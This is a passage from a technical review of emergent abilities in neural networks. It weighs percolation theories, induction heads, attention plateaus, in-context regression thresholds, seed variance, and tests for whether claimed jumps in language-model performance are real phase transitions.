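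The strength of this evidence depends on which other exponents the data can exclude. The percolation formula assumes that the model can follow chains of any length, but a two-layer transformer may be able to follow only short ones. In n round trips, an entity reaches about (p|K|)^(n+1) · (p|E|)^n properties. Setting this equal to |K| gives the number of links needed, which grows as (|E||K|)^((n+1)/(2n+1)).

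| Longest chain the model can follow | Exponent | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 link (memorization) | 1 | 2.6 times |
| 3 links | 0.67 | 1.9 times |
| 5 links | 0.6 | 1.8 times |
| Any length | 0.5 | 1.6 times |

The results count against pure memorization, but the sweep is so narrow that it can hardly distinguish between the last two rows. Lubana and colleagues used three training runs per setting and judged by eye how well the curves lined up. For one score, the probability of a valid property, exponents from 0.5 to 1 all looked plausible when they rescaled both axes. They settled on 0.5 after rescaling only the horizontal axis.

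The absolute timing is also off. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, or roughly three per class at each step, so a class has its 402 links by about step 125. Descriptive accuracy starts to climb only after about 80 times as many steps. This doesn't refute the theory, which predicts only a proportion, but the delay needs an explanation. One possibility is that a pair counts as a link only after the model has seen it four times, as in the memorization estimate. That would put the threshold at about step 7,300, close to the observed rise, but it would also raise the predicted exponent to about 0.85, which no longer agrees with the square root.

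Even a precise exponent of 0.5 wouldn't establish percolation as the explanation. Lubana and colleagues point out that the threshold for community detection, the problem of recovering hidden groups from a graph, scales in the same way. A model that inferred the classes from overall co-occurrence patterns, without following chains, could therefore show the same square-root scaling. Power laws in the timing of emergence also have other sources. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) find them in a toy model of how transformers learn to attend to a few relevant tokens.

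### The unexplained exponent

The transition for unscrambling descriptive sentences scaled as |K|^(3/2), so the sweep delayed it by a factor of 4.2 instead of 1.6, although this task should also get easier once the model knows which properties fit which entities. A separate analysis, which took the intersection of two straight lines fitted to each curve, gave an exponent of 1.4. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities to 1,800, the unscrambling exponent rose to about 2, while the exponent for descriptive accuracy stayed at 0.5.

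They have no explanation for these values, but suspect that the model also has to learn a procedure for unscrambling, which takes longer in a more complex language. The exponent also depends on how the task is scored. For the same unscrambling task, it was about 0.5 for scores based on how highly the model ranks the valid properties, 1.5 for accuracy and 2 for likelihood. The ranking scores come closest to measuring membership in a cluster, which favors the percolation account. However, a forecast based on that account of when unscrambling would emerge in a larger language would have been badly wrong.

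### A transition or a change of slope

Lubana and colleagues describe the start of the third phase as a sudden change of slope, which is compatible with a continuous transition. That description fits less well with their three-part definition of emergence, which requires "discontinuous" improvement in the version published in 2025.

A change of slope on a logarithmic time axis is also weak evidence for a transition. As with the magnet, the curves should steepen around the threshold as the system grows. The main sweep kept 90 entities in every class and varied only the number of properties, by a factor of 2.6, and the curves kept much the same shape. No one measured the theory's order parameter, the largest cluster in the model's own knowledge. Accuracy was used as a proxy, but it is closer to the share of joined pairs, which should rise without a visible break.

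### Combining skills

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) also uses a graph, in which two skills are linked if they occur together in some text. If a skill has c links on average, the largest cluster contains a share γ of all skills, where γ = 1 − exp(−cγ), and γ can be positive only above the threshold c = 1. A task that combines m skills is possible if chains of links join all of them, which happens with probability at least γ^m.

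At c = 1.5, 58% of skills are in the largest cluster, but the probability that five given skills are all in it is only 7%. That probability rises to 32% at c = 2 and 74% at c = 3. Scores on a test that needs five skills are therefore near zero at the threshold and improve quickly well above it, for the same reason that exact-match scoring gives long answers lower scores. A benchmark that mixes tasks of different difficulty averages these curves, so its curve is smoother.

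Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe a more gradual emergence of abilities. They take scaling laws as given and relate a model's loss to its competence at basic skills, without trying to describe training. They argue that if a model fails on a share θ of short texts, it fails on at most a share kθ of the longer texts made by joining k of them. Once θ has fallen by a factor of k, the model is about as good at combinations of k skills as it used to be at single skills.

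A thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and training data could never include every triple often enough for a model to learn each one separately. Arora and Goyal conclude that competence at combinations emerges at a similar scale to competence at the skills themselves. Their argument doesn't require a threshold, so the ability to combine skills need not appear suddenly. The conclusion depends on texts mixing skills more or less at random, but real texts may rarely combine some skills, such as chemistry and sonnet writing.

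### Clusters in the data

Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* applies percolation to the dataset instead of to what the model has learned. Each possible input is a point on a high-dimensional grid, and neighboring points are linked if the same rule gives the right output for both. The share of neighboring pairs that are linked, p, is a fixed property of the data. When p is below the percolation threshold, the data consist of many separate clusters, each with its own rule. Above the threshold, one cluster dominates, and learning means approximating a single complicated function.

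Close to the threshold, the cluster sizes follow a power law. In six or more dimensions, the exponent of this power law doesn't depend on the details of the grid, and the size of the k-th largest cluster is proportional to k^−2, which corresponds to α = 1 in the quantization model. If the rules are easy enough to learn, the loss should scale as the inverse of model capacity and as the inverse square root of the amount of data.

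The measured exponents are lower than predicted. A reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments found 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. Brill suggests that a model's capacity may grow with its width instead of its parameter count, which would lower the predicted exponent for parameters to 0.39. He interprets the gap for data as a sign that language models could still learn more efficiently. Both explanations are possible, but they make the theory hard to refute, since a low exponent can be attributed to room for improvement. The direct tests used simulated clusters and a nearest-neighbor method, and their results agreed well with the predictions.

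For emergent abilities, the main difference from Lubana and colleagues' theory is that p doesn't change during training. In this theory, a larger model doesn't cross a threshold. It learns clusters gradually, so even an ability that depends on a single cluster may improve smoothly.

Later work has developed the model without testing it on text. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) analyzes the same two regimes. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, Brill and Carlson (2026) split each cluster into a hierarchy of smaller ones and trained networks on the resulting data. Linear readouts recovered the hierarchy's hidden variables more accurately from the networks' activations than from the raw inputs. In principle, researchers could use this to measure how much of a known structure a network has learned. The artificial data have no tokens, and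 their inputs are not made of parts.

### What a test on real text would need

Lubana and colleagues left natural language for future work and suggested looking for similar structures in saved checkpoints of Pythia. *Phase-Transitional Scaling* fits S-shaped curves to 12 capabilities of language models and reports that the complexity of the data largely determines where each threshold lies. However, it offers percolation as one of three possible explanations, which an S-shaped curve can't distinguish. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed synthetic biographies into web text. How well the models learned the biographies changed abruptly with model size and mixing ratio, even when measured by loss. That experiment tested whether models learn stated facts, so it doesn't show whether chains of links let a model infer new ones.

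To make a percolation forecast for a real corpus, researchers would first list entities, properties and classes without looking at the model's scores. They would then count how many different pairs have appeared in the training data by each point in training. Even with a generous 10,000 nouns and 5,000 adjectives, the threshold is only about 7,000 pairs, and a single training batch of a few million tokens contains far more. Only rare or specialized concepts could still be near their threshold late in training.

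Word frequencies also matter, because common properties link many entities. If 18 of the properties in the class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties account for half of all mentions, the threshold falls from about 402 links to about 80. If the numbers of links per word follow a power law, the largest cluster can also grow with a different exponent above the threshold. The count would have to include how often each pair recurs, because the number of times a model must see a pair changes both the timing and the exponent.

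Real classes also overlap. "Tall" describes both people and buildings, so in the simple graph a model could infer from this one word that buildings laugh. The artificial language avoids the problem because its classes share no properties. For real text, researchers would need a graph with weighted links and a rule for how much evidence a chain of links provides, which would bring the theory closer to community detection.

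The most direct test would change the graph while holding the amount of data constant. Researchers could train two models on the same number of sentences and distinct pairs, but leave the few links that join the clusters out of one dataset. If percolation is the mechanism, the model trained without those links should fail on unseen pairs whose entity and property lie in different clusters, while the other model should succeed on the same pairs. Lubana and colleagues' artificial language would be enough for this test.

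## Sudden learning in attention and in-context learning

A transformer uses attention to move information between tokens, which lets it relate one word to another. An attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the inner product of that token's query with the key of each token up to that point. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, giving weights that add up to 1. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the token's representation. The full grid of weights is called the attention map.

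### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the mark "Mrs". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the token whose mark matches the current token, here "Dursley", and makes it more likely as the next token. This works even for names that never occurred in training, so it is a simple form of in-context learning, the use of information in the prompt without any change to the weights.

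*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This gap was below 0.15 early on, rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. At a gap of 0.4, a model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump. All-or-nothing scoring can't have produced the jump, because the measure is a difference between losses, which vary continuously.

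Three observations suggest that the heads caused the improvement:

- Models with a single layer, which can't form induction heads, showed no jump.
- When the researchers let each key include some of the previous token's key, a single layer was enough for an induction head. One-layer models then improved too, and deeper models improved earlier than before.
- Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models removed almost all of their in-context learning.

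For large models, the evidence was only a correlation across about 15 snapshots per training run. Olsson and colleagues point out that the models may have learned something more general at that point, such as how to combine heads in different layers, which could have produced both changes. The jump also made some predictions worse. For example, after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models wrongly expected "Dursley" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Induction heads are still a standard example of phase transitions in training, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them as its case study.

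### Three steps that depend on one another

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced the jump in a network with two attention layers and a classifier. Each prompt contains N = 8 items with their labels, followed by a target item that belongs to the same class as at least one of them. The network must choose the target's label from L = 32 possibilities. Accuracy rose slowly at first, as the network learned to pick one of the labels in the prompt at random, and then jumped to 100%. At the jump, the network began both marking previous tokens and matching the marks.

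Reddy explains this with a simplified loss that depends on three numbers:

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1)·e^(−z) + (L − N)·e^(−z′))

z = c·(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = c·e^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = b·e^a/(e^a + N)

Here, a is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, b is how strongly the second layer matches marks, and c is how well the classifier reads the label it receives. The quantity z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the prompt, and z′ is its lead over labels not in the prompt.

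All three numbers start at zero. The gradient for b contains a factor c, because matching doesn't help unless the classifier can use the result. The gradient for a contains the product b·c, because the marks don't help until the matching step uses them and the classifier uses its result. Only c can grow on its own, since the classifier can rule out the 24 labels that are missing from the prompt. This lowers the loss from ln 32 = 3.47 toward ln 8 = 2.08 and raises accuracy from 3% to 12.5%. Once c is large enough, b and a grow quickly and the loss falls sharply. The feedback is the same as in the two-parameter skills of the multilinear model, with one more factor.

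If every label appears in the prompt (L = N), there are no labels to rule out, and c has no gradient at the start either. With L = N = 8, only two of six runs learned to use the prompt, while the other four slowly settled into a poor solution. As with the staircase targets, an easy part of the task has to provide the signal for learning the hard part.

The formula leaves out noise and the finite size of the token vectors, so it explains the shape of the curve better than its timing. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study the timing in a modified transformer on a minimal task. They prove that training stays within 19 dimensions of the weight space, and find in experiments that only 3 of these account for the induction head. The time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

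### What happens on the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for changes that precede such jumps across several tasks. In their main task, a one-layer transformer reads 16 numbers. It must copy the first and then give the sum of each neighboring pair, modulo 17. Every training step uses new examples. While the loss was on its plateau, they observed four things:

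- **A partial solution.** The network soon got the first output right, since this only requires copying. In a version with multi-digit addition, it first learned the leading digit, which is the final carry (0 or 1).
- **Repeated outputs.** Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of outputs were the same as the next one.
- **Nearly parallel internal states.** The vectors that represent different output positions came to point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. (Two identical directions have a similarity of 1.)
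- **Slow progress in attention.** The share of attention on the relevant positions rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8. Much of this rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was hardly falling.

Gopalani and Hu then intervened on the attention map. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start made training faster and kept the similarity below about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights at their final values and retrained the rest, the plateau disappeared. Giving the network its final feed-forward layer or embeddings instead made little difference. The slow step was therefore learning which positions to attend to, since the network learned the arithmetic quickly once its attention was correct.

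Attention may be slow to learn because softmax can make gradients vanish. But this cannot be a necessary cause, because learning was also slow in the main experiments, which used linear attention and therefore had no softmax. Why attention is slow to learn on these tasks remains an open question.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports similar results for a task in which each output bit is the parity of a few input bits. Each drop in the loss came from the model learning which input bits matter for one output bit. The order and timing of the drops changed with the random starting weights. Longer inputs lengthened the plateau, except when the researchers intervened on attention.

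Two of the four signs also appear early in the training of language models. Gopalani and Hu had four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens after each of 100 science questions. The average similarity between the internal states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. For OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not look for partial solutions or attention progress in these models. Attention progress is hard to define for ordinary text because nobody knows the ideal attention map. The results show that language models pass through a similar degenerate state, but not that this state is linked to any later ability.

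### Attending by position or by meaning

All of the jumps so far happen as training goes on. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, instead calculate how the best solution for an attention layer changes with the amount of data. Theirs is a teacher-student model. Each sentence has two tokens, which are random vectors with d components. The teacher replaces each token with a weighted mix of both, using the weights

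(1 − ω) · (attention based on content) + ω · (fixed weights)

The fixed weights depend only on position, with 0.6 for the token itself and 0.4 for the other token. The number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much position matters.

The student is an attention layer with a single trainable vector, which serves for both queries and keys. It also receives a position vector, which it adds to the first token and subtracts from the second. There are two order parameters. One, θ, is the overlap between the student's vector and the teacher's, and the other, m, is the overlap between the student's vector and the position vector. The training loss has two important minima:

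- In the positional solution, m is positive and θ is zero, so the student's attention depends partly on where tokens stand.
- In the semantic solution, θ is positive and m is zero, so attention depends on what the tokens contain.

The control parameter is the number of training sentences per dimension, α = n/d. For a wide range of ω, the positional solution has the lower training loss below a threshold α_c, and the semantic solution does above it. At α_c the best θ jumps from zero to a positive value, and the test error drops noticeably. The threshold rises with ω, because a weaker dependence on content takes more data to detect.

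Below the threshold, attention performs worse than a simpler model that learns only four fixed mixing weights, because even attention's positional solution lets the random content of the tokens affect its weights. Attention outperforms the simpler model only past a second threshold, which was at or above α_c in every setting Cui and colleagues tried.

The jump at α_c appears when comparing finished training runs on separate datasets, one for each value of α, not during a single run. The calculation compares the lowest points of the loss but does not model how gradient descent would reach them. In the 1,000-dimensional experiments that matched the theory, training started close to the desired minimum, which for the semantic solution meant starting from the teacher's weights. From random weights, training could end in the positional or the semantic minimum, or get stuck in a third. A real network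 might therefore keep attending by position well above α_c, as in the binary perceptron's hard phase. The derivation also assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges. Cui and colleagues have not proved this, though a replica calculation supports the result.

Whether a transition is first-order or continuous can depend on the type of attention. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, calculate which attention maps are probable given the training data when a single layer learns a copying task like the first step of an induction head. They find that the transition is first-order with softmax attention, but that with linear attention it is continuous and followed by a smooth approach to the final pattern. Gopalani and Hu saw sudden drops with linear attention too, so a sudden drop during training probably doesn't require a first-order transition of this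 kind.

### Recalling known tasks or learning a general rule

Reddy's network could also have memorized a label for each class, and it was less likely to do so when there were more classes. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it learns a general rule. In their setting, a task is a vector w of 8 random numbers. A prompt gives up to 16 examples of an input x with the value w·x plus noise, and the model predicts the value for a new x. During pretraining, w always comes from a fixed list of M vectors. There are two good strategies:

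- **Recall** compares the examples with every vector on the list and averages the vectors, giving more weight to those that fit. No method does better on the training tasks, but it fails on new ones.
- **Ridge regression** estimates w from the examples alone, with a slight pull toward zero. It is the best method for new tasks.

With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like recall. With more tasks, it moved gradually toward ridge regression. When the number of tasks M was held fixed, training on more prompts per task favored recall up to a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, more data brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, even though recall has the lowest possible training loss.

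The change from one strategy to the other therefore becomes steeper as data increase, as expected near a phase transition. Raventós and colleagues conclude that it would be perfectly sharp with unlimited data, but they are extrapolating from a fourfold range of batch sizes and a doubling of training time.

The threshold number of tasks roughly doubled each time the task dimension doubled. It was lower with weight decay and in a smaller transformer, where it lay between 2^11 and 2^12. With 2^13 tasks, the smaller model would be above its threshold and the larger one below. A larger model can thus need more tasks before it stops memorizing, whereas abilities are usually described as emerging with size.

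Below the threshold, the small model first approached ridge regression during training and later moved away from it. The number of steps before this reversal scaled as about M^0.47. A general ability can therefore appear partway through training and then fade as the model memorizes its tasks.

### An exact theory for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solve a simpler version of the regression problem. Apart from one small extra term, their model predicts

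ŷ = x·Γŵ, with ŵ = (d/ℓ) · (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_ℓ x_ℓ)

where d is the dimension of the task and ℓ is the number of examples in the prompt. The vector ŵ is a rough estimate of w, and the trained matrix Γ corrects it. Because the prediction is linear in Γ, pretraining is an ordinary regression with about d² unknowns. Lu and colleagues calculate its error when d is large, the prompt length and the number of tasks k grow in proportion to d, and the number of pretraining prompts n grows as d².

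They measure generalization by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With noise-free data, very long prompts and plenty of pretraining, this gap is

1 − k/d for k below d, and 0 for k above d

When k is less than d, the k task vectors cover only a fraction k/d of all directions. The model learns to ignore the other directions, so it misses the part of a new task that lies in them. The transition at k = d is therefore continuous. With shorter prompts, the transition is smoother, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

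The threshold is proportional to the dimension, consistent with what Raventós and colleagues found, but it is far lower than theirs. For d = 8, the theory predicts 8 tasks, while the transformer needed more than 16,000. One likely reason is that Γ can store which directions the tasks occupy but can't pick a single task from a list, as recall does. The amount of training may also matter. When Lu and colleagues trained ordinary transformers in up to 80 dimensions, the gap came close to zero somewhat below k = d, but they used at most 64,000 different prompts. The standard runs of Raventós and colleagues used 128 million, which gave the model far more opportunity to memorize.

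More data can also make the linear model suddenly worse. With unlimited tasks, very long prompts and a noise variance of 0.01, the error falls from 0.52 at n = 0.5d² prompts to 0.20 at 0.9d², rises to 1.01 at 0.99d², then falls to 0.02 at 2d². The peak occurs where the number of prompts equals the number of unknowns, so the model can only just fit the noise. Ordinary transformers had a similar peak, at a number of prompts that grew roughly as d². Lu and colleagues don't expect this peak in language models, which rarely see the same text twice.

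Some steps of their derivation are heuristic, though simulations agree with the results. Neither study gives a testable threshold for language models because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

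## Whether language models jump on continuous measures

Tests for jumps in language models rely mostly on benchmark scores and losses. If all-or-nothing scoring were the only source of jumps, the jumps should disappear on continuous scores. They persist on some benchmarks, but several explanations remain possible.

### Models compared at equal loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used pretraining loss as the control parameter. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. The points for all three models fell on nearly the same curve when scores were plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when scores were plotted against compute. A small model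 trained for a long time therefore did about as well as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner.

On eight of the benchmarks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so scores from guessing would vary by only about 0.4 points around 25%, and even a small improvement would have been visible. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks that improved late are harder.

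They propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A threshold in loss implies one in model size. For a fixed number of training tokens, they write the loss as

L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L_∞ is the part of the loss that remains however large the model is. If an ability appears at a loss of η, it appears at a size of

N = N₀ · (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

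More training data lowers the loss at every size, so a smaller model can reach η.

On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both began to beat chance at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score fell before that point, but a model can lower its average score from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the questions, by giving each option 25% instead of always putting all its probability on option A. Only scores below 0.75 are therefore better than guessing. Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the comparison in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on those tasks, though they had to guess how the scores were normalized.

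### A bend is not yet a transition

Du and colleagues propose a formula in which performance is zero above the threshold loss and some decreasing function of loss below it. The formula doesn't require a jump at the threshold, and the measured scores climb gradually. The curve therefore bends at the threshold, as the order parameter does in a continuous transition, although a smooth curve that is nearly flat at first can look the same.

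A transition should sharpen as the system grows, but the curves for 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters coincide over a 21-fold range of model size. The overlap is good evidence that loss predicts scores, and for the same reason it offers no support for a transition that sharpens with model size. (Some other quantity, such as the amount of data, might be the relevant system size.)

The shared threshold of 2.2 is some evidence of a common structure behind several abilities, because such a structure would make them improve together. However, two of the four benchmarks are exams of the same kind, and the other two are the same test in different languages, so the four amount to roughly two independent cases. Du and colleagues tested continuous scores only on the exams. GSM8K requires a chain of reasoning and an exactly correct final answer, so its flat stretch may come from how it is scored.

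The 2.2 threshold also applies only to their tokenizer and text mixture. They found that loss predicts scores in the LLaMA and Pythia model families too, but they couldn't test the threshold there. The largest Pythia model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers did not release intermediate checkpoints.

### The same network trained hundreds of times

Scaling plots usually contain one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained 200 small transformers at each size on addition and 250 at each size on counting, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. In the addition task, the digits of the answer were in reverse order, with hints to mark their positions. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.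 In the counting task, they counted from one number to another, training on sequences of up to 30 numbers and being tested on sequences of 60.

At many sizes, some networks handled the longer problems well and others failed, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common result on addition jumped from failure to success at a certain size. The average accuracy and the share of runs with an accuracy above 20% rose much more gradually. Zhao and colleagues could produce a scaling curve with a sharp jump or a nearly straight one by choosing different seeds for the same task and training settings.

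Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change. The smallest networks all failed at addition, and a group of successful runs first appeared at three layers (with the width fixed) or at two attention heads per layer (with the depth fixed). They interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. It was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a single run per size would usually have overestimated it.

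On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Among runs with more than 50% accuracy, the average rose throughout. The overall average dipped because runs became less likely to succeed, and anyone who saw only that average might have concluded that wider networks count less well.

The addition results still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues also scored them with a continuous measure instead of exact match. They took the largest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test problems. The measure is strict, since one bad token determines the score for a whole answer, but it can't create a gap by rounding results to right or wrong. The groups were less distinct for counting.

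### Two groups on MMLU

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU training questions, using 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture.

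With 5% MMLU data, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0%. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher. The groups at 10% also appeared in the log-likelihood of the correct answers. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the best-fitting distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. The loss on the training text had only one peak, so the split was not just a side effect of general variation between runs.

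The split is weaker evidence about knowledge. A model that guesses scores 25% on MMLU, so a score near 0% means that it isn't giving valid answers. The groups differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format, though some copies in the upper group also recovered part of the original model's knowledge. Measuring log-likelihood doesn't remove the problem, because a model that hasn't learned to answer with a letter will give every letter a low probability.

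Reinitializing the upper layers is also a limited substitute for independent training. All copies share the lower layers, which may hide variation that would arise in full pretraining. But reinitialization also destroys the layers closest to the output and leaves little time for them to recover, which may add variation that pretraining wouldn't produce. The comparison of model sizes is confounded by differences in training length. With 10% MMLU data, every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 25% or more, but these copies trained for five passes over the data and copies of the smaller models for only two.

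In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. A network could learn the correct grammatical rule or a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb. When 90% of the sentences in one part of the training data favored the correct rule, three-layer networks scored around 70% on new sentence types, while most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The average in this task also jumped, from near 0% to about 80%, when the share of helpful sentences reached 10%, so an average over many runs does not always change gradually.

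### A threshold or a lottery

Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean step, with failures up to some size and successes after it. The step could fall between any two neighboring sizes. A fixed threshold would also produce a clean step, but it would appear in the same place every time the experiment was repeated.

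A few repeated runs reliably show that results vary only when the chance of success is fairly close to 50%. At 50%, five runs will all have the same result only 6% of the time. At 90%, all five will succeed 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Du and colleagues trained three large models in separate runs, and all three rose above chance on MMLU at about the same loss. This is some evidence against the idea that random variation between runs determines whether a model improves on MMLU. But three runs can't rule out a moderate failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues studied much smaller models.

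A gradual success rate doesn't rule out a phase transition either. In the simplified magnet, a block of 100 spins with an average magnetization of 0.76 points up 88% of the time and down 12% of the time, and is never at 0.76 itself. A small system near a first-order transition should therefore show two groups whose proportions shift gradually. To test this, researchers would have to vary something other than size, such as the data mixture, and check whether the success rate changes more steeply in larger networks. The addition and counting experiments instead plot their results against size.

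### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A flat benchmark score could also come from two trends that cancel. Wu and Lo tested 56 language models on six multiple-choice tasks and sorted the questions by difficulty. They scored each answer by −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options. On easy questions, scores improved with training compute, then got worse, then improved again. On hard questions, scores got worse first and then improved. The average stayed flat until scores on the easy questions began to rise again, and then climbed quickly.

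The results on the hard questions arise because a distraction misleads medium-sized models. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models assigned an average probability of 29% to the answer that would be right without the negation and 18% to the correct one.

The main weakness is that Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty using the scores of the same models whose trends they then plotted, namely all those below the point where accuracy took off. If these models mostly guess, the "easy" questions will include many that they happened to guess right. A model with different guesses will then seem to get worse on easy questions and better on hard ones, and the two effects will cancel because of how the questions were sorted.

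Some of their examples fit this suspicion. When asked which product comes from cacao seeds, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters gave chocolate a probability of 71%, while one with 1 billion parameters gave chocolate and soy sauce 32% each. The larger model is more likely to have spread its guesses more evenly than to have unlearned what chocolate is made from. When Wu and Lo used accuracy instead, the hardest questions no longer showed a clear recovery. The pattern was absent from three tasks that improve steadily with scale, but luck would also matter less on those tasks. A stricter test would sort the questions by difficulty using some model families and plot the trends of others.

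Their data also show that the jump in arithmetic depends on which continuous score is used. When they used the correct option's raw probability, without dividing by the total for all options, the sharp rise in arithmetic disappeared, but the one in MMLU remained.

### Sudden changes under a smooth loss

Averages can also hide sudden changes within a single run. Kangaslahti and colleagues found such changes by splitting the loss along the directions in weight space where its curvature was greatest at successive checkpoints. When they grouped tokens this way in their addition model, tokens that require carrying made up 97% of the purest group, compared with 51% when they grouped tokens by ordinary loss curves.

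With randomly chosen directions, the purest group still reached 90%, so finding the carrying skill doesn't depend much on which directions are used. But the share of groups showing a late breakthrough fell from 35.5% to 3%, so that result does depend on the choice. The definition of a breakthrough is also loose, because every curve has a point of fastest acceleration, however small the change. The method therefore gives stronger evidence that distinct skills underlie the average than that models acquire them in jumps. Applying it to large models would require frequent checkpoints and a way to choose directions that takes less compute.

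In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong looked for a jump in the text a model writes. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, with five seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, several measures changed together while the loss fell smoothly. The average length of correctly spelled words began to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. These changes are visible on a linear time axis and in the average over the seeds.

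Hong and Hong present the agreement between their measures as evidence of a real reorganization, but the measures are not independent. One of them splits the text into windows of 21 words and divides the variance of the number of correct words by its mean, then does the same for incorrect words. If a share q of words is correct and words are correct independently of one another, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As spelling improves, the first ratio falls from 1 toward 0 and the second rises from 0 toward 1. Hong and Hong interpret this reversal as a sign of the transition, but any improvement in spelling, however gradual, would produce it. Gradual improvement would not explain the short-lived fluctuations they also report. A word also counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the scoring is still all-or-nothing. They studied one model size and did not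 identify an internal change.

### Six tests for a claimed jump

None of the jumps described above passes all six of these tests.

| A claimed jump needs | Without it, the jump could be | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A continuous score | An effect of all-or-nothing scoring | MMLU keeps its bend. Arithmetic loses its sharp rise on raw probabilities. |
| Enough test items | Earlier progress that was too small to register | MMLU has 14,042 questions. Du and colleagues dropped a BIG-Bench task because its test set was too small. |
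| Several seeds | A lucky or unlucky run | Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 networks per size, but only on small synthetic tasks. |
| A linear axis | A steady trend that looks sudden on a logarithmic axis | Hong and Hong used linear training time. Wu and Lo used the logarithm of compute. |
| A single task | Several trends added together, or a model learning the answer format | Addition and counting qualify. MMLU mixes 57 subjects and also tests the format. |
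| An identified internal change | A change in output with no new structure behind it | Induction heads in small models qualify. None of the studies above found a comparable mechanism. |

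## Predicting emergence in larger models from smaller ones

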